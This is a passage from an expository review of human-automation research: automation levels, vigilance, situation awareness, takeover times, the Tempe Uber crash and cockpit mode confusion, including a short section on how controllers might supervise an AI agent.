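- **Level 3, "advanced automation".** The system may operate with limited or no real-time intervention by the end user.

The agency also divides Levels 1 to 3 into A and B. At Level 1A the system helps a person with information, and at 1B it helps with a decision. At 2A, cooperation, the system does tasks assigned to it in advance, and the person can check each decision. At 2B, collaboration, the person supervises more loosely, and the two can redistribute tasks as the situation changes. People can still intervene to a limited extent at 3A, but not at 3B. These details may change, because in June 2026 EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a version of its guidance that extends to Level 3. The 2024 guidance covered only Levels 1 and 2.

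The table shows what happens to a conflict tool on all three scales as its designers change one feature at a time.

| What the tool does | Ten levels | Stages it covers | EASA level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts past conflicts overnight for a statistical record | 1 | Acquiring, analysing | 0 |
| Alerts the controller to a conflict | 1 | Acquiring, analysing | 1A |
| Also lists a few safe turns | 3 | Acquiring, analysing, deciding | 1B |
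| Proposes a single turn | 4 | Acquiring, analysing, deciding | 1B |
| Sends the turn to the pilot if the controller approves | 5 | All four | 2A |
| Sends it after 15 seconds unless the controller vetoes it | 6 | All four | 2A |
| Sends it at once, then informs the controller | 7 | All four | 2B |
| Sends it at once, and alerts the controller only if it can't find a safe turn | 9 | All four | 3A |
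| Sends it at once, and no controller can intervene | 10 | All four | 3B |

The EASA placements from 2A upward are less certain than the rest, because the agency's short definitions don't mention vetoes or messages to pilots. "Acting" here means issuing the instruction, since a pilot still has to accept it and turn the aircraft.

The scales give different weight to the same changes. An alert scores 1 out of 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale even if the calculation behind it is far beyond what a controller could do. Moving from approval to veto raises the tool only one level on that scale, and arguably not at all on EASA's, but it reverses what happens when a busy controller fails to respond. The aircraft stays on course if the tool needs approval, but turns if the tool acts unless vetoed.

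Other important changes don't affect a tool's place on the ten levels or the four stages. Its level is the same whether it proposes a bad turn once in ten attempts or once in a million, and whether it warns eight minutes ahead or one. Engineers could also replace its hand-written rules with a learned model without changing its place. EASA's scale would then apply to the tool, though it may already have covered the rule-based version, because the agency also counts some rule-based reasoning as AI.

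### What more automation does to performance

The scales would be more useful to designers if higher levels of automation had predictable effects on people. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues looked for such effects in 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They treated a system as more automated if it covered later stages, had a higher level within a stage, or both.

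Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by score, treating scores as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1. A value of +1 means every increase in automation came with a higher score.

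On average across the experiments, routine performance improved with more automation (0.51, from 16 experiments) and operators rated their workload lower (−0.24, from 12). Situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, fell (−0.29, from 11). With more automation, people also performed worse when it broke down and they had to do the task themselves (−0.34, from nine). Results for workload and awareness varied a lot. Workload ratings rose with more automation in two experiments, and awareness improved in two.

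Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The 2014 results also suggest that performance after a breakdown drops sharply when automation goes from only providing or analysing information to helping choose an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

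The second figure is striking but rests on little evidence, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, according to the results listed for each. Onnasch's team suggested as an explanation that people who choose an action themselves keep better track of the situation and so are readier to take over. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reported results consistent with this. When a computer located and identified a target but the pilot still decided whether to release a weapon, the pilot responded faster to a monitoring task than under full automation.

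For the conflict tool, the steep loss would come when it goes from warning of a conflict to proposing a turn. On EASA's scale this is only the step from 1A to 1B, and the controller keeps full authority. If the result holds, a designer can't assume that advice is harmless just because a person still makes the decision. Onnasch's team also found no degree of automation that brought benefits without some added risk, so a medium level isn't necessarily best.

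### The nuclear control room studies

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students trained on a simple task just for the study. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear plants, doubt that the results apply to professionals. They examined the four experiments that used other participants and found little sign of the trade-off. Airline pilots performed better with more automation, but air traffic controllers showed no effect on any of the six measures, and military personnel planning drone routes did worse on the routine task. Four experiments are too few to rule out the trade-off among professionals, but they give little reason to assume it exists.

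They then tested the prediction directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews followed test procedures for a pressure relief system in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. They worked at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was fully manual. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how crews handled a failure.

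Other simulator studies had similar results. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes a 2009 experiment in which automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, while operators helped when something failed. Specialists searched the data for moments when the crews had lost track of the plant and examined 17 probable cases, but did not find the expected loss of performance. In a 2002 experiment at a simulator owned by the French electricity company EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on failures, awareness or workload. Most participants were engineers working alone rather than licensed crews.

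Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2019 study wasn't a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which is about automation that stops or gives wrong advice. Their most serious objection is that the computerised procedures kept working, and the failure was a valve in the plant that stuck open. It is hardly surprising if better support helps a crew deal with a broken valve.

The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. Its test of awareness asked crews which plant measurements were important at a given moment. Wickens and colleagues argue that an operator could know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had said in their 2018 presentation that the test responded to differences between scenarios. This shows that the test measures something, but perhaps not knowledge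 of the plant's current state.

The study had only eight crews in each condition, so it could have missed a real effect. Crews reported more difficulty staying in touch with the process as automation increased, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to measured performance than to these reports, which is generally sensible, but less so when the performance measure may have tested the wrong kind of failure.

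In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues compared three levels of automation in the complex work of railway signalling. Workload fell as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted running, and performance varied least between signallers at the highest level. But disruption to the trains differs from a failure of the automation that routes them, so these results don't show how signallers would cope with such a failure.

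Researchers could settle much of the dispute by testing how professionals respond when the automation itself fails. They might randomly assign licensed controllers to a tool that only detects conflicts, one that proposes turns, or one that sends turns unless the controller vetoes them. After a long period of normal traffic, the tool would miss a conflict or choose a turn towards a third aircraft. Before the failure, the researchers would measure routine performance and ask controllers where particular aircraft were and what those aircraft would do next. Afterwards, they would record how soon the controllers noticed the error and whether they kept the aircraft apart.

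If Wickens and colleagues are right, the controllers who received proposals should do better than those who received only warnings in normal traffic, and clearly worse after the failure. If Jamieson and Skraaning are right, the difference after the failure should be small or absent. The experiment would be expensive because a failure can surprise each controller only once, so the researchers would need many controllers. Until someone runs it, designers have reason to test how crews cope with bad advice from their own tool, whatever its level of automation.

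### Does automating a task leave the rest unchanged?

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, object that lists and levels imply a designer can take a task from a person, give it to a machine and leave the remaining work unchanged. Critics call this assumption the substitution myth. Dekker and Woods argue that automation changes the work because people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. Instead of asking who does what, they would ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

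The conflict tool removes some of the controller's work and adds some, and its level of automation doesn't show how much. Without the tool, a controller looks for a conflict, thinks of a few possible turns and chooses one. When the tool proposes a turn, the controller has to judge an option they didn't think of, work out whether the tool accounted for the storm, and decide whether there is time to find something better. They may also have to explain to the next sector why the aircraft is coming from an unexpected direction.

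Practitioners have had trouble with the levels too. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the FAA on airlines that had trained pilots to think of cockpit automation as a fixed ladder of levels. Several later gave this up. Pilots choose the autopilot, flight director, autothrottle and flight management system separately and in many combinations, which don't form a single sequence. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone in the audience found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

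Even determining a system's level of automation can be difficult. In a 1998 study, nuclear specialists classified six simulated scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification by counting how often and for how long automatic devices and operators acted. They could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios, depending on the formula they used.

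David Kaber, an engineer who helped develop the levels, accepts that experiments have given inconsistent results. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he defends the levels as convenient and as the best guidance human factors researchers can currently offer designers. He would rather refine them than abandon them without a replacement. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also argues that the model would be more useful in design if it were simplified in some respects and elaborated in others.

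Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust a poor predictor, and that relying on the levels discourages people from looking for something better. They have a point about prediction. When they worked on designs for highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or with one that coordinates the rest, and whether one crew member should communicate with an agent privately or the whole crew should share the conversation. They found no useful guidance in research on levels.

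But a designer still has to specify whether the controller's silence means yes or no, and the levels are a concise way to do that. Dekker and Woods's objection also depends on being able to describe what the machine now does, so that someone can study how the work changes in response. The levels therefore seem more useful for description than for prediction. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a similar conclusion from a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, who saw function allocation as a way to explore the trade-offs between alternative designs. A team taking that approach to the conflict tool would try several versions with working controllers before choosing one, and would check whether each version created new tasks as well as whether it removed the intended ones.

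### Shifting tasks during the work

A designer can let the division of work change with the situation. Taylor and colleagues attribute many of the unwanted effects of automation to designers who fix its type and level in advance. Adaptive automation instead moves tasks between person and machine during operation, usually according to the operator's workload. The conflict tool might normally propose turns but send them itself when the controller is overloaded.

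A system that adapts to a controller's workload needs a signal that the workload has changed. It could use the number of aircraft in the sector, the controller's performance on a secondary task, or physiological signals such as heart rate. A count of aircraft is simple and predictable but does not reflect fatigue, which physiological signals may pick up.

In a 2005 laboratory study, Kaber and colleagues had 40 people perform a simulated air traffic control task, with a secondary task to measure their workload. When workload was high, the computer took over part of the job, and the researchers varied which of the four stages it supported. This adaptive help was better than none. People adapted to it better when the computer took over actions than when it took over analysis or decisions, and the difference was clearest after they returned to manual control. This is a reason to be cautious about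 a conflict tool that takes over decisions at busy moments, even though controllers would probably most want it to do so then.

Moving a task back to the person can also help. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitored an automated engine display during a simulated flight while they did other tasks. All the groups were poor at noticing when the automation failed. The researchers then gave some participants manual control of the engine task for ten minutes, alongside their other tasks, before returning it to the automation. Those participants detected more failures afterwards than people whose engine task had stayed automated throughout.

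Both experiments used simplified tasks and short sessions, so they don't establish that controllers would benefit over months of work. De Winter and Dodou raise a similar doubt about a 2008 system that calculated a driver's workload from the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road, and delayed messages accordingly. They question whether such precise calculations remain valid outside the laboratory, where many other things affect a driver.

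A system that adapts to workload can also become unstable. Suppose the conflict tool starts sending turns when there are more than 15 aircraft in the sector and stops when there are 15 or fewer. If traffic hovers around that number, control could pass back and forth every minute. Engineers can reduce this by using separate thresholds, for example by having the tool take over above 15 aircraft and hand back control below 12. The problem is harder when the trigger is a measure of workload, because taking over a task lowers that workload.

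The controller must also know at every moment which tasks are theirs. If the tool has just gone back to proposing turns but the controller thinks it is still sending them, nobody tells the aircraft to turn. A clear announcement would help, but it would interrupt a controller who may already be busy. A handover can also come too early, since a fall in the number of aircraft doesn't mean that the controller has caught up with what the tool did before the handover.

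Designers can avoid some of these problems by letting the operator decide when to shift tasks to or from the machine, which researchers call adaptable automation. The operator would then know about every change because they made it. But deciding to hand over a task takes attention, and an operator who is already overloaded may recognise the need too late.

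## Monitoring and situation awareness

Operators can take back a task in time only if they know what the machine has been doing and what the aircraft or plant will do next. Researchers study this with three ideas that people often confuse. Vigilance is sustained attention to rare signals. Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. Operators are out of the loop when they no longer follow a process closely enough to take it over promptly.

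Monitoring, situation awareness and being in the loop are distinct, and a controller can do well on one and badly on another. Someone who watches the radar for an hour without a lapse may still misjudge which of two aircraft will reach a crossing point first. A controller who has just had a thorough handover briefing may have an accurate picture of the traffic before starting to monitor it. A controller can also be out of the loop while looking at the screen, if a computer has made every decision for the past hour and the controller no longer knows why each aircraft is where it is.

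### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they were well trained and motivated but missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes the test Mackworth devised. People watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white dial, one step per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred steps, the pointer skipped a step, and they had to report each skip. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

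Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours. People who took a break recovered completely. Others received a telephone message after an hour urging them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. But performance did not change when people were warned that an aircraft on a second display was entering a danger zone and that they should expect more signals.

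Fewer detections don't necessarily mean that people have become worse at seeing the signal. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide whether a signal is present, separates sensitivity from the criterion, meaning how sure someone has to be before reporting a signal. If H is the proportion of skips an observer reports and F is the proportion of ordinary steps they wrongly report, then sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F) and the criterion is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. In these made-up results, detections fall by a similar amount for three different reasons:

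| Observer | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later, if more reluctant to report | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, if less able to see a skip | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Later, if not looking a fifth of the time | 67% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The observer in the last row is as sensitive as ever when looking, but the calculation suggests both lower sensitivity and more reluctance to report. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, explains why these causes have been so hard to separate in experiments. Early investigators thought that observers mostly became more reluctant when events came slowly and lost sensitivity when events came fast. More recent researchers doubt the loss of sensitivity, partly because observers in many studies made very few false reports. If F is already close to zero, it can hardly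 fall further, so growing reluctance can look like declining sensitivity.

The remedy for missed signals depends on why people miss them. A brighter signal helps someone who has trouble seeing it, but someone who has stopped looking needs a break or a different job. Watching for something rare seems to be hard work, so boredom and idleness may not explain the misses. Grier (2003) found that people reported high workload and stress in two vigilance tasks while their performance declined in both.

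Mackworth's observers watched one display and knew what the signal looked like, and it came far more often than serious faults do in an airliner. Operators in a cockpit or control room have many displays, may not know what form a fault will take, and break off to answer the radio or read a checklist. Experiments with several displays have given conflicting results. The National Academies describe one in which the performance of people watching three displays began to decline from the first signal. In others, people watching six to 36 sources showed little or no decline over several hours, though they missed signals throughout. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on visual attention, which she took from Mackworth, is therefore too definite for a working control room.

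### What pilots think about while monitoring

In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet became absorbed in a burned-out indicator light and did not notice that they were descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by formally giving one pilot the job of monitoring, which includes calling out when the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) measured how well 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots monitored during the same simulator sessions that tested their manual flying and navigation.

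The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 per cent, and only one pilot made all nine. Performance did not decline over time, even though the flights averaged 16.5 minutes and most of the decline in laboratory experiments usually comes within the first 15. A pilot who missed a callout may still have noticed the altitude and said nothing.

Pilots made 82 per cent of their callouts when they were free to monitor, but only 42 per cent when they were talking or working the equipment as a callout came due. They apparently did not try to schedule the other work around callouts, and perhaps they often couldn't, since a controller expects an answer.

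Casner and Schooler asked pilots every two minutes what they were thinking about, and in 36 per cent of the answers it was something other than the flight. On arrivals, where one altitude follows directly after another, pilots who reported wandering thoughts soon after a callout was due had made 68 per cent of those callouts, compared with 91 per cent for pilots thinking about the flight. On approaches, which left gaps between callouts, pilots with wandering thoughts had made 92 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for those thinking about the flight. Casner and Schooler suggest that pilots saved their daydreaming for the gaps when they could, but the approach numbers are small, and the 92 per cent represents 12 callouts out of 13.

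Responsibility for flying seemed to affect pilots' thoughts more than automation did. When the flying pilot used the most automation available, both pilots were mainly watching it, yet monitoring pilots reported unrelated thoughts 41 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for flying pilots. The monitoring pilot's thoughts differed little whether the other pilot used automation or flew by hand.

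An earlier study by the same two researchers, *Thoughts in flight* (2014), supports part of the usual case for automation. They let 18 pilots choose how much automation to use on an arrival into New York. When the pilots used more automation, 56 per cent of their answers concerned the flight more broadly, such as planning ahead, compared with 29 per cent when they used less. Unrelated thoughts were about equally common at both levels of automation, but pilots reported them 21 per cent of the time when they were meeting the required altitudes and speeds, and 7 per cent when they were missing them.

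Pilots chose the level of automation themselves, and only 24 of the 144 answers came from the lower level, so the comparison between levels is weak. Casner and Schooler also expected more daydreaming on long real flights than in short tests with an experimenter sitting behind the pilot. Their findings suggest that making automation more reliable could make pilots' attention worse. Having pilots talk briefly about where they are and where they are going is a promising remedy. In a 2006 study by Casner, pilots who did this no longer lost track of their position when using advanced navigation equipment.

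### Measuring situation awareness

Endsley defines situation awareness at three levels. The first is perceiving the relevant facts, such as an aircraft climbing through 31,000 feet. The second is understanding what they mean, for example that the aircraft is climbing towards another's altitude. The third is projecting what will happen, such as that the aircraft will be too close to each other in two minutes.

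Keeping this picture current takes effort. Adams and Pew argue in *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* that people have to build it actively, and that doing so competes with the task itself for mental resources. Bainbridge described plant operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who suddenly has to take over from automation doesn't have that time.

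Endsley introduced the best-known test in the 1980s, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Suppose researchers want to know whether a new radar display gives controllers a better picture:

1. The researchers and experienced controllers list what someone working this sector needs to know, and turn the list into questions.
2. A controller handles 14 simulated aircraft. After 11 minutes, without warning, the simulation stops and the screens go blank.
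3. The controller marks each aircraft's position and altitude on an empty map. This tests perception.
4. The controller says which aircraft have strayed from their clearances and which can no longer follow their routes because of a storm. This tests understanding.
5. The controller says which pairs will come too close in the next five minutes if nobody acts. This tests projection.
6. The simulation resumes. The researchers score the answers against its records, repeat the test at other unpredictable moments, and compare controllers using the old and new displays.

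This controller might place 12 of the 14 aircraft correctly, spot the only one that has strayed, and name one of three developing conflicts. A single average would hide that the controller sees the traffic well but predicts it badly.

The main objection to SAGAT is that it tests what people can remember with the screens off. An experienced controller may not memorise an altitude that is always on display, and so gets a lower score despite working efficiently. The questions can also teach people what to watch for next time. Stopping the simulation might disrupt the work, although Endsley reported in 1995 that pilots could still answer accurately several minutes into a freeze. SAGAT can't be used in live operations, because real traffic can't be frozen.

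In the Situation Present Assessment Method, controllers answer timed questions with their screens on, so knowing where to look counts as awareness. But the questions add to the controller's work, and a slow answer may mean only that the controller was busy. Asking people to rate their own awareness is quick, but people don't know what they have missed. Eye tracking shows where people looked but not what they understood. Researchers can also introduce an error, such as a pilot reading back the wrong altitude, and time how long the controller takes to notice. This method is the closest to the actual job, but it tests only awareness of that error.

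### Taking over from automation

Endsley divides the out-of-the-loop problem into noticing that the automation has failed and working out what state the system is in. *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) examines the decisions people make after a failure. Participants chose driving routes with or without an expert system, a program that applies written rules to give advice. Depending on the level of automation, the system recommended a route, acted with the participant's consent, acted unless the participant vetoed it, or acted alone. The system then failed, and participants had to choose for themselves.

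After the automation failed, people who had been working with full automation took longer to decide than people who had been choosing routes unaided. They also understood the situation less well, although they had perceived the basic facts about equally well. This suggests the cause was not simple inattention, since people who had stopped looking should have missed the facts too. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from working out an answer to passively receiving one.

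The experiment used a fairly simple task, and the nuclear crews tested by Jamieson and Skraaning in 2019 showed better awareness with more automation. But those crews had computerised procedures that kept working throughout. Both results could be right if automation, while it works, helps people follow a process but leaves them less prepared when it stops.

Driving simulators are the largest source of data on takeover times. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Average takeover times ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, with an overall mean of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they had a handheld device.

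Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked drivers to take control from the automation when nothing was wrong. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds for those who had only been monitoring and 6.1 for those who had been reading. A designer who allows only the median time would give half the drivers too little time.

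A driver with a hand on the wheel is not necessarily ready to take control. *Transition to manual* (Merat et al., 2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control. Pilots in cruise usually have more time than drivers to avoid a collision, but they may need it to understand a more complicated situation.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed the woman behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019.

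The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her previous movement. It had no provision for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid unnecessary braking. The warning therefore sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory emergency braking while the computer was driving.

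The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for most of the last six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and cited Uber's poor supervision of its operators and weak safety culture as contributing factors. Uber could review recordings of its operators but rarely did. Several months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second person in the car. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

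Mackworth's experiments don't fully explain this crash, because the operator was looking at something else rather than straining to watch the road. She had already covered the route many times with the computer driving. Her lapse was more like that of the pilots who let their minds wander when they expected nothing to happen, although theirs was less conspicuous and less was at stake. Those pilots still made most of their callouts, so the evidence on monitoring is no excuse for watching a phone.

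Uber's design was flawed because the warning came only 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone with the takeover times measured in simulators. The car's safety therefore depended on one person watching the road continuously for a whole shift. If the software had warned the operator when it first detected something, she would have had more than five seconds, enough for many drivers in those studies. Warning that early would also have produced many false alarms, which operators might have learned to ignore. A second person or a check on where the operator was looking would have avoided that problem.

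### Does "loss of situation awareness" explain anything?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that concepts such as complacency, their main example, and situation awareness are folk models because they give a failure a familiar name without breaking it down into measurable parts. Their objection would also apply to the explanation that the Tempe operator lost situation awareness.

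It is circular to say that a crew flew too low because they had lost situation awareness when the only evidence of the loss is that they flew too low. The explanation is also hard to refute, because an investigator can credit any crew that lands safely with good awareness. Dekker and Hollnagel add that people apply concepts such as situation awareness to situations they were never meant to cover.

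Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance, by comparing what an operator believes with what is true. They cited a large body of experiments. Awareness and performance can differ because an operator who understands the situation can still choose badly or mishandle the controls, and one who misunderstands it can succeed by luck. The concept also helps designers choose a remedy. A controller who has too much to do needs less work, while one who misunderstands the traffic may need a better display.

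Dekker and Hollnagel would want a model that specifies what operators do and makes predictions that could fail. For example, it might predict how often a pilot needs to check the altimeter to catch a deviation in time, which researchers could test with an eye tracker. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens judge the concept of situation awareness by whether measures of it respond to changes in the task and predict performance. Endsley and Kiris provided some evidence that they do when they found that people with poorer awareness also took longer to decide.

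One experiment could address both demands. Researchers would freeze a simulation, score each controller's awareness, and record the controller's workload and where they had been looking. They would then resume the simulation, introduce a fault, and time the response. The concept of situation awareness would be useful if the awareness scores predicted response times better than gaze and workload did. Otherwise, the simpler measures would be enough.

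The reply is convincing for awareness that researchers measure before they know the outcome. It is much less convincing for accident reports, because nobody measured the crew's awareness during the flight. If investigators report that the pilots believed they were at 3,000 feet and explain which display led them to believe it, adding that the pilots had lost situation awareness gives readers no new information. The phrase can also do harm, since courts and inquests have treated such a loss as something a practitioner did wrong.

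Other researchers want to keep the concept but stop applying it to individuals. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), a reply to a later article by Dekker, argues that systems, rather than people, lose situation awareness. On this view, an investigator at Tempe would ask why the operator learned that someone was in the road five seconds after the car's sensors detected them. That is a better question than whether she had lost awareness, but answering it would not settle how much responsibility she bears.

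### Monitoring an AI agent

In their 2026 study of British controllers, Procter and Rouncefield accept that critics have called situation awareness diffuse, but find the concept useful for describing how controllers keep track of each other. Controllers notice how busy a colleague is and when that colleague is free to talk. They take more shortcuts with experienced colleagues whose style they know, and make their intentions more explicit with newcomers.

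A controller supervising an AI agent may get none of these cues. A busy colleague may talk faster or stop answering questions, but an agent near its limit may keep issuing instructions at the same pace. Designers would have to decide what the agent should display instead. Procter and Rouncefield studied controllers' current work, so they could not measure how well anyone would monitor such an agent.

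Older vigilance research found that observers are most likely to suffer a real loss of sensitivity when signals are hard to distinguish from the background, events come quickly, and the task relies on memory. A controller checking an agent could face all three conditions. A bad clearance may look just like a good one, and to recognise it the controller has to remember the other traffic and predict its movements.

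Airport security agencies keep baggage screeners alert by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures. An air traffic agency could similarly have its AI agent occasionally propose a bad clearance, block it from reaching the pilot, and immediately tell the controller whether they caught it. This kind of feedback reduced the decline in detection over time in Mackworth's experiments. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling controllers right after each planted error that it was a test might preserve their trust, and the agency could try this in a simulator first.

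## Mode confusion and automation surprises

Operators can watch an automatic system closely and still be wrong about what it will do, often because they misunderstand its mode, the setting that determines what it does with a given input. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner in which pilots enter either a rate of descent or a descent angle on the same display, depending on the mode. A rate of 2,500 feet per minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees look almost the same. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 620 feet per minute, so a pilot who enters that angle in the wrong mode could descend four times as fast as intended.

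That pilot would have made a mode error, which is an action that suits one mode while the machine is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* treats mode error as a joint breakdown, because it takes both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input depending on the mode. An automation surprise happens when the machine does something its operator did not expect and cannot at once explain. Mode errors often lead to surprises, but a machine can also surprise an operator who has done nothing, for example by changing mode on its own.

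Paying more attention to the mode display doesn't always prevent mode confusion. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* lists three difficulties: identifying the current mode, understanding what the machine does in that mode, and predicting what it will do next. A pilot who checks the display more often should get better at identifying the mode, but will still make the wrong prediction if they have learned the wrong rule for how the machine behaves in it.

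### Why automation surprises people

Early automatic systems had few modes, and only the operator could change them. The flight management systems that Sarter and Woods studied gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude, and some of the rules for using them depended on each other. For instance, if pilots programmed a descent into the computer but did not also set a lower altitude on a separate panel, the aircraft would stay at its cruising altitude past the point where the descent was supposed to start.

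These systems also change mode without a command from the pilot. If the pilot of a Boeing 737-300 selects too high a rate of climb and the speed drifts out of the safe range, the autopilot stops holding the selected rate and switches to a mode that protects the speed. The rate of climb can then change sharply.

Mode changes are easy to miss. Pilots may have to combine a short mode label on one display with target values on another and the programmed route on a third, and the effects of a change may not appear until much later. Sarter and Woods cite the crash of an airliner at Bangalore in 1990. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its selected altitude when the pilot selected a lower one, the selection also put it into "open descent", a mode that reduced the engines to idle and ignored the altitude limits in the computer. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot probably did not expect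 a mode change and so did not look for one. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact.

### What pilots could not predict

Sarter and Woods studied these problems in three stages, all with the 737-300. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of those pilots agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to answer, so these percentages may be too high for the whole airline. The incidents the pilots described are more useful, and included 28 reports of mode changes that the pilot had not commanded and 38 about how the computer calculated and flew a descent.

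The researchers then watched ten crews training to fly the aircraft. The crews learned routine operations quickly, but in their last sessions they still had trouble with the same things experienced pilots had reported.

For the final study, Sarter and Woods built the difficulties into an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty pilots flew it one at a time. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 for an airline, and six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilot did and asked questions at quiet moments. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route.

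The pilots did much worse with unusual situations. Just before take-off, the researchers asked them how they would abandon it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward again if the pilot only pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out that step, and one of the four who included it thought of it only as standard procedure. Only three pilots could name all three ways of leaving the approach mode once the aircraft was following the landing beams, and seven could name none. When the researchers cut off the beam that guides the descent, some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display where the indication had disappeared.

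Some of these results come from what pilots said they would do. Two suggested holding the thrust levers back by hand, which might have worked. The researchers also deliberately chose rare events, so the study doesn't show how often such gaps cause trouble on ordinary flights. Routine flying may never expose them, and one pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Experience helped with some questions. Five of the 14 experienced pilots could not say what happens when the selected climb is too steep, compared with all six trainees.

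### Clumsy automation

Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits for NASA, used the term "clumsy automation" for technology that helps most when operators have little to do and adds work when they are already busy. The flight management computer fits this description. During cruise, a pilot has time to type in a new route, and the computer steers for hours. Near the airport, a change of runway can require the pilot to type in and check a new approach while slowing the aircraft, lowering the flaps and answering the controller.

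Experienced pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment had learned to work around this. When they had to join a new course soon after take-off, 13 of the 14 used the simple selector panel, whereas five of the six trainees used a mode that required typing into the computer. For an unplanned descent at 29,000 feet, when there was more time, 11 of the experienced pilots used the computer. Falling back on a few familiar modes is sensible when pilots are busy, but it gives them little chance to discover what they misunderstand about the others.

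### Is poor feedback to blame?

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) blamed such problems on poor feedback, whereas many people blamed too much automation. One of his cases was a China Airlines Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in an outer engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it.

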